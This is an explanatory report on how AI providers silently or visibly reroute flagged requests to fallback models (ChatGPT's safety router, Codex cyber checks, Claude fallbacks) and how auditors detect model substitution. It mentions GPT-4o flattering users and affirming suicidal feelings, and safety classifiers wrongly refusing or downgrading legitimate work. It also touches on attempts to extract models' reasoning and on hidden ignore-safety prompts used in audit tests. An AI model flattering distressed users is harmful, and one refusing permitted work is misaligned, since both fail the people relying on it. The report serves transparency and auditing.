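OpenAI soon changed which model the router used. On October 3 it updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, which it had trained to recognise distress better. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* quotes the company's announcement on X that sensitive parts of conversations would now go to that model. According to a support document quoted by Digitpatrox, OpenAI made the change because GPT-5 Instant now did as well on such questions as GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning model.

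The new rule, set out in OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), covered the automatic setting as well as GPT-4o. Anyone who repeated Lex's test in mid-October might therefore have seen a different model name even if the triggers hadn't changed.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 Instant. Another language model graded the answers, and each score is the share that broke none of OpenAI's content rules on the subject. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). OpenAI chose hard cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. The August version's low scores may help explain why OpenAI first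 planned to send distressed users to a reasoning model instead.

The addendum evaluates the model that receives the routed messages. It doesn't mention the router or `gpt-5-chat-safety`, and it gives no figures for how often the router acted or how often it acted on harmless messages.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day, estimates that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% suggested psychosis or mania.

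At such low rates, even an accurate classifier will flag many harmless messages. Suppose a classifier caught every message with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, a figure invented for illustration. In 100,000 messages there would be about 50 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 95% of the flagged messages would be harmless. OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements in a footnote, comparing them to tests for rare diseases, but doesn't apply it to the router.

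Lex takes the harmless reroutings as proof that OpenAI's classifiers were poorly tuned. But the same reroutings could equally come from a classifier that OpenAI had set to miss as few people in danger as possible, or from a policy of rerouting emotional conversations in general. To calculate an error rate, a researcher would also need the messages that the router handled correctly and OpenAI's criteria for correct routing.

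### The case for the router and the objections

OpenAI's case for routing was that its reasoning models, as it reported in September, followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts. A further argument applied to people using GPT-4o, because OpenAI had rolled back an update to that model in the spring for excessive flattery. The Decoder noted that the updated model had even affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones.

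In October, OpenAI added evidence from clinicians who compared answers from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5. The newer model gave 39% fewer undesired answers in difficult mental-health conversations, 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance. Each comparison used between 507 and 677 answers. The clinicians agreed with each other about what made a good answer 71% to 77% of the time.

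These results support moving a person in crisis from GPT-4o to the October version of GPT-5. They apply less well to the router that users found in September, because the clinicians assessed the later model and OpenAI published no results for `gpt-5-chat-safety`. They also don't show that a cheerful message to a persona needed a different model.

Many critics accepted the router's goal but objected to the lack of choice. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield reported that users couldn't turn the routing off and that it wasn't clear when switches happened. One user he quoted called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield compared the complaint to having parental controls locked on in a home without children, but wrote that OpenAI has a responsibility to vulnerable users, particularly young ones.

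The switches disrupted some people's work. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying subscriber wrote that they couldn't keep a conversation on GPT-4o and found the replacement more limited, which affected ongoing projects. The subscriber said support staff had attributed the changes to a "safety routing" test. In another post, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reported seeing a "GPT-5 used" label in GPT-4o conversations. ChatGPT may therefore have displayed some switches, although something other than safety routing could have caused the label. The user asked OpenAI to document the triggers and let users lock a thread to one model, because developers and researchers otherwise couldn't trace the cause of a change in behaviour.

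Lex raises a different objection. If OpenAI explains the system mainly as a response to acute distress, people whose friendly messages it reroutes may conclude that the company considers them a crisis case. Lex also thinks the routing conflicts with a September 16 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to "treat our adult users like adults", and that silent switching could breach consumer law.

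A visible notice would have met some of these objections without removing the safeguard. It would not have satisfied people who wanted GPT-4o to answer every message, and a clumsily worded notice could harm someone in distress. OpenAI did not explain in its public statements that autumn why it named the active model only when a user asked.

### Complaints in the Keep4o movement

Users who wanted OpenAI to preserve GPT-4o organised on X under the hashtag #keep4o. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 1, 2025 and March 31, 2026. Wu defined a set of categories and used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into them, and 57,419 were clear enough to classify.

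The theme closest to routing, "Model Configuration Interventions", also includes changes to system settings, safety mechanisms and limits on the model's behaviour. It was the main subject of 4,540 posts, or 7.91% of those classified. Wu coded users' demands separately. Of the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand, 5,746 (20.85%) called on OpenAI to stop or reverse such interventions or repair their effects. The second count is larger, probably because each post could have only one theme but several demands.

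The most common demand was for accountability, which appeared in 12,748 posts (46.26% of those with a demand). This included calls for OpenAI to disclose and explain all major changes to its models, not only routing. Among the posts opposing interventions, 39.2% also argued that the available alternatives were inadequate, and 30.5% cited GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers. These users were complaining about the replacement they got as well as the lack of notice.

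The figures come from people who chose to join a campaign, and the average account wrote almost ten posts. Wu had tested the categories for users' reasons by having one person and five language models recode a sample of 200 posts, but hadn't yet run the same tests on the themes or demands. The study is good evidence that interventions in the model's behaviour were a substantial grievance within the movement, but it can't show how many ChatGPT users shared that grievance or whether the people who complained about routing had experienced it.

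### The router after GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to company figures in eWEEK's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI also promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Existing GPT-4o conversations moved to newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

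GPT-4o's retirement removed the most noticeable form of the switch. Under the October rule, sensitive messages from GPT-4o users went to GPT-5 Instant. If OpenAI kept that rule after GPT-4o was gone and an Instant model was the default, most sensitive messages would have gone to the model that was already answering, and the model name would rarely have changed.

OpenAI was also changing the systems around the router. On December 11, 2025, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it stopped automatically sending harder questions from users on the Free and Go plans to a reasoning model. The entry doesn't mention sensitive conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced age prediction, which uses account details and patterns of use to estimate whether a user is under 18 and adds safeguards if so. Users can check whether these safeguards apply to them, and adults can have them removed by verifying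 their age with a selfie. The September router gave users no comparable way to check or appeal.

By mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for complex tasks, which users could turn off in settings. When the extra reasoning is brief, ChatGPT may not show that it took place. The page doesn't mention sensitive topics, so it is unclear whether the setting would affect safety routing. By then, OpenAI had also introduced the safety summaries described earlier for rare, high-risk conversations, and these don't require a switch. On October 7, 2026, GPT-6 became the model for ordinary chats, with Sol for most paying users and Luna for the Free and Go plans. The release-note announcement doesn't mention safety routing.

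These pages don't show whether the safety router still runs. If someone sent Lex's two requests to ChatGPT in late 2026 and saw the same model name both times, OpenAI might have retired the router, the router might have picked the model already in use, or the safeguards might now work without changing models.

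## What have coding tools revealed about fallback models?

Coding tools have given outsiders clearer evidence of safety routing than ChatGPT did, because they write detailed logs and their makers document some of the log fields. During 2026, OpenAI sent flagged requests in Codex, its coding agent, to an older model, and Anthropic did the same with flagged requests to Claude Fable 5. Both companies publicly acknowledged this, so the disputes were mostly about whether users could see when a particular request was rerouted.

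### Codex and the log of February 12

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, a level for models that could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three cyber tests. One of these tests, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in real web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it, a small improvement over the 87% scored by the previous Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

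OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), warns that OpenAI may automatically route requests with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. The post carries the launch date, but OpenAI could have added the warning later, and only an archived copy from that day could prove otherwise.

The switch lowered performance more on some tasks than on others. In the results OpenAI published at launch, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 62.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, they scored 56.8% and 55.6%. Someone fixing ordinary bugs might not have noticed the switch by judging the quality of the answers.

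One subscriber did notice a change on February 12, writing in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become much slower that afternoon and felt very different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and posted one entry. It records a `response.completed` event, which marks the end of a streamed answer, and lists the model as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`.

The entry's details are consistent with each other. Its Unix timestamps put the start of the response at 20:41:09 UTC and the end at 20:41:12, and Codex logged the event less than a second later. The model is also plain GPT-5.2, which OpenAI names as the fallback, rather than GPT-5.2-Codex, which an outdated setting might have selected.

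The published log entry doesn't include the requested model or a reason for the switch. The subscriber's account is the only evidence that the request was for GPT-5.3-Codex, and readers have to infer the likely reason from OpenAI's documentation. Log text is also easy to edit before posting. The entry is still credible because OpenAI had described this same switch and soon changed Codex to warn users about it.

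Without the log, the slowdown would have been weak evidence, because speed alone can't show whether a safety switch was the cause. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user estimated that the new model was about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex, although OpenAI had advertised it as 25% faster. The user wondered whether launch-day load was to blame.

The Hacker News subscriber later reported that the switch had returned even though they had verified their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for people who do legitimate security work. OpenAI presents it as the way for affected accounts to regain GPT-5.3-Codex. The verification might not have taken effect yet, or another rule might have applied. But the later report is much weaker evidence than the first, because the subscriber posted no second log and relied on how different the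 model felt.

### When Codex began to show notices

According to OpenAI's documentation from that period, an alpha version (an early test release) of the Codex command-line tool had the notices, and OpenAI expected to add them to its other clients within days. The page has no date, but the history of Codex's published code provides one.

On the evening of February 16, Pacific time, Matin (2026) added a warning to the client in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*. According to the change's summary, the client reads the model's name from the `openai-model` response header, the response body, or both. If that name differs from the requested model, the client shows one warning for that turn. The warning explains the switch to GPT-5.2 and directs the user to identity verification and an explanation of the cyber checks.

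The subscriber's log predates this change by four days. On February 12 the server was already sending the fallback model's name to the user's machine, but users had to turn on logging to see it. Most users probably got the notice after February 16, since they first needed a release that contained it.

The next day, developers added a separate notification named `model/rerouted` so that other programs built on Codex could display the switch in their own way. *codex-protocol* (2026) describes the notification as deliberately generic and mentions capacity planning as a possible future use. *Feat*, the code change that introduced the notification, lists only one permitted reason, `highRiskCyberActivity`, so the mention of capacity planning isn't evidence that OpenAI was already switching models to save capacity.

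According to Matin's summary, the client compares the requested and reported model names and, if they differ, shows a safety explanation without receiving a separate message from the server about the reason. If OpenAI's server had substituted a model because of an outage, the February client could have displayed the same cyber warning. The notice is therefore evidence that the names differed, but the reason it gives is reliable only if the developers were right to assume that nothing else causes a mismatch.

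### How many users, and how many mistakes?

OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but its documentation gives no number of users or requests. Even a small share of traffic could include a large share of people who work on security, because their requests look most like the ones the classifiers are meant to catch.

OpenAI acknowledged that its systems might occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asked users to report mistakes with the `/feedback` command. In the forum thread, a user reproduced what appears to be an OpenAI statement promising notices in every Codex client, and complained that the company was locking people out through false triggers.

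The reports continued after notices arrived. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog guide from April, refers to dozens of false-positive reports on Codex's GitHub page and cites four of them. One user was reorganising the interface of their own software, another was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third was working on a video-download tool that used the user's own browser cookies. The guide quotes OpenAI collaborators replying to one report that it would help them tune the classifier, but they did not confirm that the classifier had made a mistake in that case.

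Account-level checks make such reports hard to interpret. According to the guide, OpenAI can reroute all of an account's requests for a time after repeated flags. A user whose harmless request was rerouted because of earlier flags could therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier had flagged that request.

A commenter called connorshinn offered another explanation in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, writing that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. The comment quotes OpenAI's general description of its cyber checks but no statement from the company about a bug, so this remains one commenter's claim.

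OpenAI says its API safeguards differ from those in Codex. The `cyber_policy` error described earlier interrupts a developer's work, but no one can mistake it for a response from the requested model.

### Fable 5's fallback in the apps and the API

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback was automatic and labelled in Anthropic's apps but optional in the API. On June 9, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained to developers how to recognise a block and a fallback.

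Their guide lists three kinds of blocked request: offensive cybersecurity, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. It describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative.

When a classifier blocks a request and the developer has set no fallback, the API returns the ordinary success code, 200. The refusal is in the body of the response:

- `stop_reason` has the value `refusal`.
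- `stop_details` can give a category, which is `cyber`, `bio` or `reasoning_extraction`, and a short explanation. It can also be empty.

A program that checks only for network errors would therefore count the refusal as a successful request.

If the developer has turned on the fallback, Opus 4.8 answers and the response's model field names it. The `usage.iterations` record lists each attempt. In the guide's example, Fable 5 received 408 input tokens and produced no output, while Opus 4.8 received 412 and produced 264, so Opus 4.8 wrote the whole answer. The model field alone wouldn't establish this, because it would also name Opus 4.8 if Fable 5 had begun the answer.

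A researcher who saved only the visible text and the handoff markers described earlier would undercount fallbacks. When a classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 has produced any text, the streamed response starts with Opus 4.8's answer and contains no fallback event. The guide calls this retry invisible. Turns affected by sticky routing don't have a marker either. Bricken and colleagues tell developers to rely on `usage.iterations` in the final record, which covers both situations.

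The API can also refuse because the fallback failed. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded or the developer has reached its rate limit, the API returns a refusal with a `recommended_model` field, which names a model to try directly. The same prompt could therefore produce an Opus answer and then a refusal a minute later, even though the classifier's decision hasn't changed.

### Why evaluators had to search the logs

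*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, claims that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they had received Fable 5 or a lesser model "under the same name". Anthropic's documents contradict the part about the name for cyber and biology requests, where the apps labelled the switch to the fallback model and the API response named Opus 4.8. The claim better fits Fable 5's hidden limits on AI-development requests, which a later section covers.

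According to the article, most evaluators used the API, but some had trouble because they ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, which recorded model switches in a separate log event and not in the text of the answer. Automated benchmarks usually collect the answer and score it, so these evaluators had to search the logs for the event and match it to the task to find out which model had written each answer.

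The article also reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. But a classifier can interrupt an answer partway through, so some answers contain text from both models. A single Claude Code session can also use both models at once, because Claude Code can start subagents, which are additional model sessions that handle parts of a task. If a classifier blocks one subagent's request, only that subagent moves to Opus 4.8.

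Anthropic said under 5% of sessions were affected. Evaluators found higher rates, but they counted tasks rather than sessions, and their tests contained far more science than typical use does. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks in its main index, most of them science questions. Evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure, but they show that people in an affected field can't learn much about their own risk from an average over all sessions.

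How evaluators treated fallbacks could change a score drastically. The testing company Vals AI ran its benchmarks with the fallback turned on, then calculated a second score that counted every refusal as a failure. Its overall index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions, then, Fable 5's safeguards had refused and Opus 4.8 had answered correctly.

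Evaluators on Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks by which model had done the work. Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined rate of 22.0%. If all tasks are weighted equally, these rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, but the reported figure is 35%. That figure may count something else, such as every task with at least one refusal, or the combined rate may weight tasks differently. Anyone publishing a fallback rate therefore needs to define the unit it counts.

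### The July allegation about Claude Code

Opus 4.8's name in a log is evidence of a fallback, but it doesn't prove that the user saw a notice. According to a second-hand summary of an allegation dated July 30, 2026, one path through Claude Code switched models without the notice or opt-out that Anthropic had promised. This remains an allegation unless Anthropic confirms it or someone else reproduces the switch.

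A fault of this kind is plausible in complex software. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that retry buttons, regenerated messages and continuations after a tool call often build their own requests and can omit the fallback settings. In the API, that omission would cause a refusal, not a hidden switch, so it can't explain the allegation by itself. But a separate code path could similarly omit a notice or ignore a user's choice.

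The older model's name in the log could also have an innocent explanation. A subagent might have fallen back while the main session stayed on the newer model, leading the user to think that the whole session had switched. To support the allegation, a researcher would need the user's setting, the outgoing request, the complete reply and a screen recording, all from the same moment, and would need to identify which agent sent the request. A second person should then test the same version of Claude Code on both the suspect path and an ordinary one.

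### Current rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's newer models have more complicated rules than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains what can happen when a classifier flags a request in the company's apps.

| Type of request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 4.8 may answer |
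| Dual-use biology, such as some virology | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
| A small set of work on advanced language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Under these rules, the fallback model's name suggests why a conversation was rerouted. If the conversation moves from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, the cyber classifier is the likely cause. A move to Opus 5 suggests the cause was biology or AI development. The page has no rules for Sonnet 5.5, so a researcher testing that model can't assume it follows the same pattern.

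Anthropic promises to show a notice for every fallback and label the response with the name of the model that answered. Automatic switching is on by default. If users turn it off, the conversation pauses when a classifier flags a request, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. The same controls apply in Claude Code and the web, desktop and mobile apps. API developers still have to set up fallbacks themselves.

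After a switch, the app's model menu stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation. This can mislead a researcher who starts recording after the switch. From the next message onwards, the client presumably requests and receives Opus 4.8, so the requested and reported models match. The researcher would need to see the turn on which the switch happened, or its notice, to know that the user hadn't chosen the older model.

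The text that triggered a switch may also be missing from the user's messages. Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results, saved memory and material from connected services. So if someone copies a flagged question into an empty conversation and Opus 5.5 answers it, that doesn't show the original switch was random. Anthropic also says it is adding signals of an account's trustworthiness to its safeguards, so they could treat the same material differently on another account.

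Anthropic has changed how it bills for blocked requests since June. When Fable 5 launched, the company didn't charge for input if a classifier blocked a request before the model had produced any output. It now charges for that input when the block comes from the biology, AI-development or reasoning-extraction classifiers, which it says have its lowest false-positive rates. Cyber blocks are still free at that stage, which implies that the cyber classifier flags harmless requests more often than the others do.

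When a fallback model answers, Anthropic charges that model's rates. This partly addresses a complaint in the Hacker News thread about Codex, where one commenter called it stealing to charge for a request and have a worse model handle it. This billing may also help researchers, because a bill that lists usage by model is a record separate from the on-screen notice.

### What an open-source client adds

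Codex's command-line tool is open source, so outsiders could read its code and change history to date its warning to February 16 and learn the exact condition that triggers it. They can also add their own logging and compile the program. Claude Code is closed source, so researchers who want the same information have to extract code from each release, record the traffic or trust Anthropic's documentation. They can see that a notice appeared, but it is harder to establish the rule that triggers it.

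Access to a tool's code doesn't guarantee a detailed record of each request. The Codex log entry from February included a model name but no reason. Anthropic's API can return the policy category, along with the model and number of output tokens for each attempt. If that response is accurate, a researcher investigating a single disputed answer could learn more from it than from Codex's open code.

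Neither client contains the provider's classifiers or models, and both rely on the server for the name of the model that answered. In Codex's published code, the client compares that name with the one the user requested. If the server returned the requested name, no warning would appear, even if a different model had written the answer.

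## How can a model be identified when its label is missing or doubted?

If an answer has no model name, or one the researcher has reason to doubt, she can examine the answer itself. Models differ in their choice of words, often consistently enough that she can identify a model from statistical patterns in its answers, a method called model fingerprinting. Researchers have used fingerprinting mainly to check resellers, companies that sell access to other firms' models. Safety routing by a model's own maker is harder to detect this way.

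### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it, because a language model can't look up which program is running. It produces a likely reply, and the name in that reply comes from either the system prompt or its training.

A model asked to identify itself may only repeat the name its provider put in the system prompt. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models from companies other than Meta the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI." The models then identified themselves correctly far less often, though some answers contradicted the prompt. Even without the false prompt, models gave only a family name and a developer. When asked for their size or numerical precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A model's self-description is therefore little help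 in telling a large model from a smaller one in the same family.

Training data can also lead a model to give the wrong name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this identity confusion, which includes claiming to be another model, naming the wrong developer and linking to another company's documentation. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to provoke such mistakes, models that named the wrong maker most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. So if a service that advertises a little-known model says it is ChatGPT, that may be an ordinary training error.

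Providers can also stop a model from naming itself. Ox Alpha appeared anonymously on the model marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, and users tried about 300 times to make it reveal its identity without getting a credible answer. Zhipu AI then announced that Ox Alpha was its model GLM-5.3-Flash. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) put the same questions to the public version, which readily identified itself as a GLM model from Z.ai, Zhipu's brand.

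In September 2025 Turley said that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. If OpenAI does this by putting the name in the system prompt, the answer is no more independent than the label in the network traffic. A self-report is more useful when it contradicts the label, because a provider has little reason to make a model give a different name from the one advertised. Even then, the researcher needs other evidence to rule out the possibility that the model misidentified itself.

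### Comparing two sets of answers

Statistical tests do not rely on the model to identify itself. In a two-sample test, the researcher sends the same prompts to the service she doubts and to a copy of the model that she knows is genuine. She then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Models choose their words partly at random, so even two genuine copies will give different answers, and the test has to find a difference larger than this randomness would normally produce.

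Gao, Liang and Guestrin's Model Equality Testing is the usual starting point. It compares completions by counting the positions at which two of them match, and combines the counts into one number, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the result should be close to zero. To decide how far from zero is too far, the researcher pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real split gives a larger value than 95% of the random splits, she rejects the hypothesis that the sets came from the same distribution, with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it when the service is honest.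 *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao's team applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the reference.

A rejection shows that the answers differ but not why. In one comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the MMD test flagged a Mistral service in every trial. The service had left out a space at the start of each answer, and once the researchers restored it, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

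### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' own test looks at how surprising each answer would be if the reference model had written it. It has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a set of ordinary prompts. The experiments used 100 at a time from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. For each prompt, she requests one answer from the service and generates 100 answers with the reference model on her own machine.
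3. She uses the reference model to score all the answers. At each token, the model ranks every token it could have produced, from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0, and more surprising answers score higher.
4. For each prompt, she finds where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If 62 are lower and 4 are equal, its position is (62 + 4U)/100, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the tie.
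5. She checks whether the positions for all the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service is running the reference model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. If another model wrote the answers, the positions will tend to bunch up. The researcher measures the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

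Here n is the number of prompts, r(i) is the i-th smallest position, and the sum runs over all n positions. Each term compares a position with where it would be if the positions were evenly spread. The researcher rejects the match if an honest service would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time.

The test sends each prompt to the service only once, and the prompts look like normal use, so a provider would find it hard to recognise the audit and behave well while it runs. However, the researcher needs the genuine model's internal rankings, and in practice she has to run the model herself to get them. She can do that with Llama or Gemma, whose weights are public, but not with GPT-5 or Claude.

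Zhu and colleagues simulated services that sent a share of requests to a substitute, varied that share from none to all, and averaged the detection rates across those shares. Quantised models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory and money, were the hardest to detect. The average detection rate was 0.64 for a 4-bit version of Llama and 0.39 for a 4-bit version of Gemma, but only 0.05 for an 8-bit version of Gemma, no better than the false alarm rate. Hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90.

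### What Cai and colleagues found about close substitutes

Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in other methods. They trained classifiers to distinguish text by four models from text by quantised versions of the same models, using 10,000 training samples for each version. Accuracy was about 49% to 52%, no better than chance. In earlier work, this kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in distinguishing different models and about 80% in distinguishing larger from smaller models in one series, so the method works when the models differ enough.

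Standard exams didn't expose quantisation either. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its quantised version 77.84%. The researchers couldn't rely on exact matches between outputs either. They set Llama and Gemma models to always pick the most likely next token, which should in theory make the output identical everywhere, but across 100 prompts no commercial service's answer exactly matched the local one. Differences in hardware and software can change a word, which then alters everything after it.

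They also tested random substitution, in which the provider usually serves the advertised model but sometimes a cheaper one. The MMD test failed to detect the substitution when 20% of answers came from a quantised version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It rejected the match about 5% of the time, as often as it would for a provider that always served the advertised model.

A safety fallback is usually a different model, not a quantised copy, so the quantisation results probably understate how easily safety routing can be detected. The random substitution result is more relevant, because a safety router by design redirects only some requests.

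### How a small share of substituted answers hides

Suppose a share q of answers comes from a substitute. The distribution of answers that the researcher receives is then a mixture:

served = (1 − q) · reference + q · substitute

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, take the difference in probability for every possible answer, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Subtracting the reference from both sides of the mixture formula gives

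served − reference = q · (substitute − reference)

so the distance between the served answers and the reference is q times the distance between the two models. If the two models are 0.8 apart and the provider substitutes 5% of answers, the researcher has to detect a distance of 0.04.

The number of answers she needs depends on what the test measures. Many tests compare averages, such as average answer length or surprise. Substitution shifts the average in proportion to q, while the random error in an average of n answers shrinks only with the square root of n, so she needs a number of answers proportional to 1/q² to keep the error smaller than the shift. The rank-based test follows the same rule when q is constant. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts it needs is inversely proportional to a squared distance, and mixing in genuine answers multiplies that squared distance by q².

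The researcher can detect substitution with far fewer requests if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the reference never gives, because one such answer is enough. If the substitute gives one with probability t, each request reveals the substitution with probability q · t, so the number of requests she needs grows only as 1/q. The table compares the two methods for an invented case in which the test of averages needs 100 answers to detect complete substitution, and half of the substitute's answers are ones the reference never gives. The last column gives the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer.

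| Share of answers substituted | Answers needed, test of averages | Answers needed, impossible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 5 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 598 |

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, built an audit called IRIS around this idea. It asks for random digits or coin flips, because language models are bad at being random and each is bad in its own way. A response that is very unusual for the reference counts as a "tell". Tells are rarely quite impossible for the reference, so the auditor first measures how often the reference and the substitute each produce them. She can then estimate the substituted share:

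q ≈ (observed tell rate − reference tell rate) / (substitute tell rate − reference tell rate)

If the reference produces tells 1% of the time, the substitute 41% and the service 9%, then q, the share of the service's responses that come from the substitute, is about 0.08/0.40, or 20%. When q is so small that most tells come from the reference, looking for tells no longer has an advantage over a test of averages.

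In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected 30% substitution in 85% of cases on average and raised false alarms in 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough to qualify. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences in numerical precision and software. It will therefore flag many services that run the right model in a slightly different way.

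### Forty Questions

When a researcher suspects a swap, a test that identifies which model the answers most resemble is often more useful than one that only detects a difference. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) presents such a test, using everyday questions such as "Name a bird. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few answers, but each also has unusual answers that it repeats. For example, one model might repeatedly answer "petrichor" when asked to name a smell, while most others say "lavender".

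Parikh built profiles of 94 models from up to eight answers to each of 96 questions. To identify an unknown model, the method adds up a score for each candidate over all the answers received:

score = Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how many times the candidate gave that answer when Parikh built the candidate's profile, N is how many times it answered the question, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models plus one. If N is 8 and V is 20, an answer the candidate gave six times contributes log 0.61, and one it never gave contributes log 0.01. The added 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a candidate. The method selects the candidate with the highest total.

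The method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from one answer to each of forty questions, compared with 1.1% by chance. With five questions, accuracy fell to 28.1%. The method also identified all ten models that Parikh queried under code names through another host, DeepInfra, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 100%.

Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, which passes requests for open models to competing providers. Each endpoint is one provider's version of one model. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. Ninety-two endpoints matched their advertised model, and the table shows the other four.

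| Claimed model | Closest profile | What follow-up tests suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 under Llama's name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Probably K2.5 with its reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved: a newer release or a hidden prompt |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved: later runs pointed to Grok 4.5 instead |

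The Llama case is the strongest because three kinds of evidence agree. Based on the endpoint's answers, Llama 4 Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 candidates. When the endpoint was asked its name, two of three replies said Gemma 4. For three test messages, OpenRouter billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which exactly match Gemma 4's counts. Maverick's counts were 15, 40 and 21.

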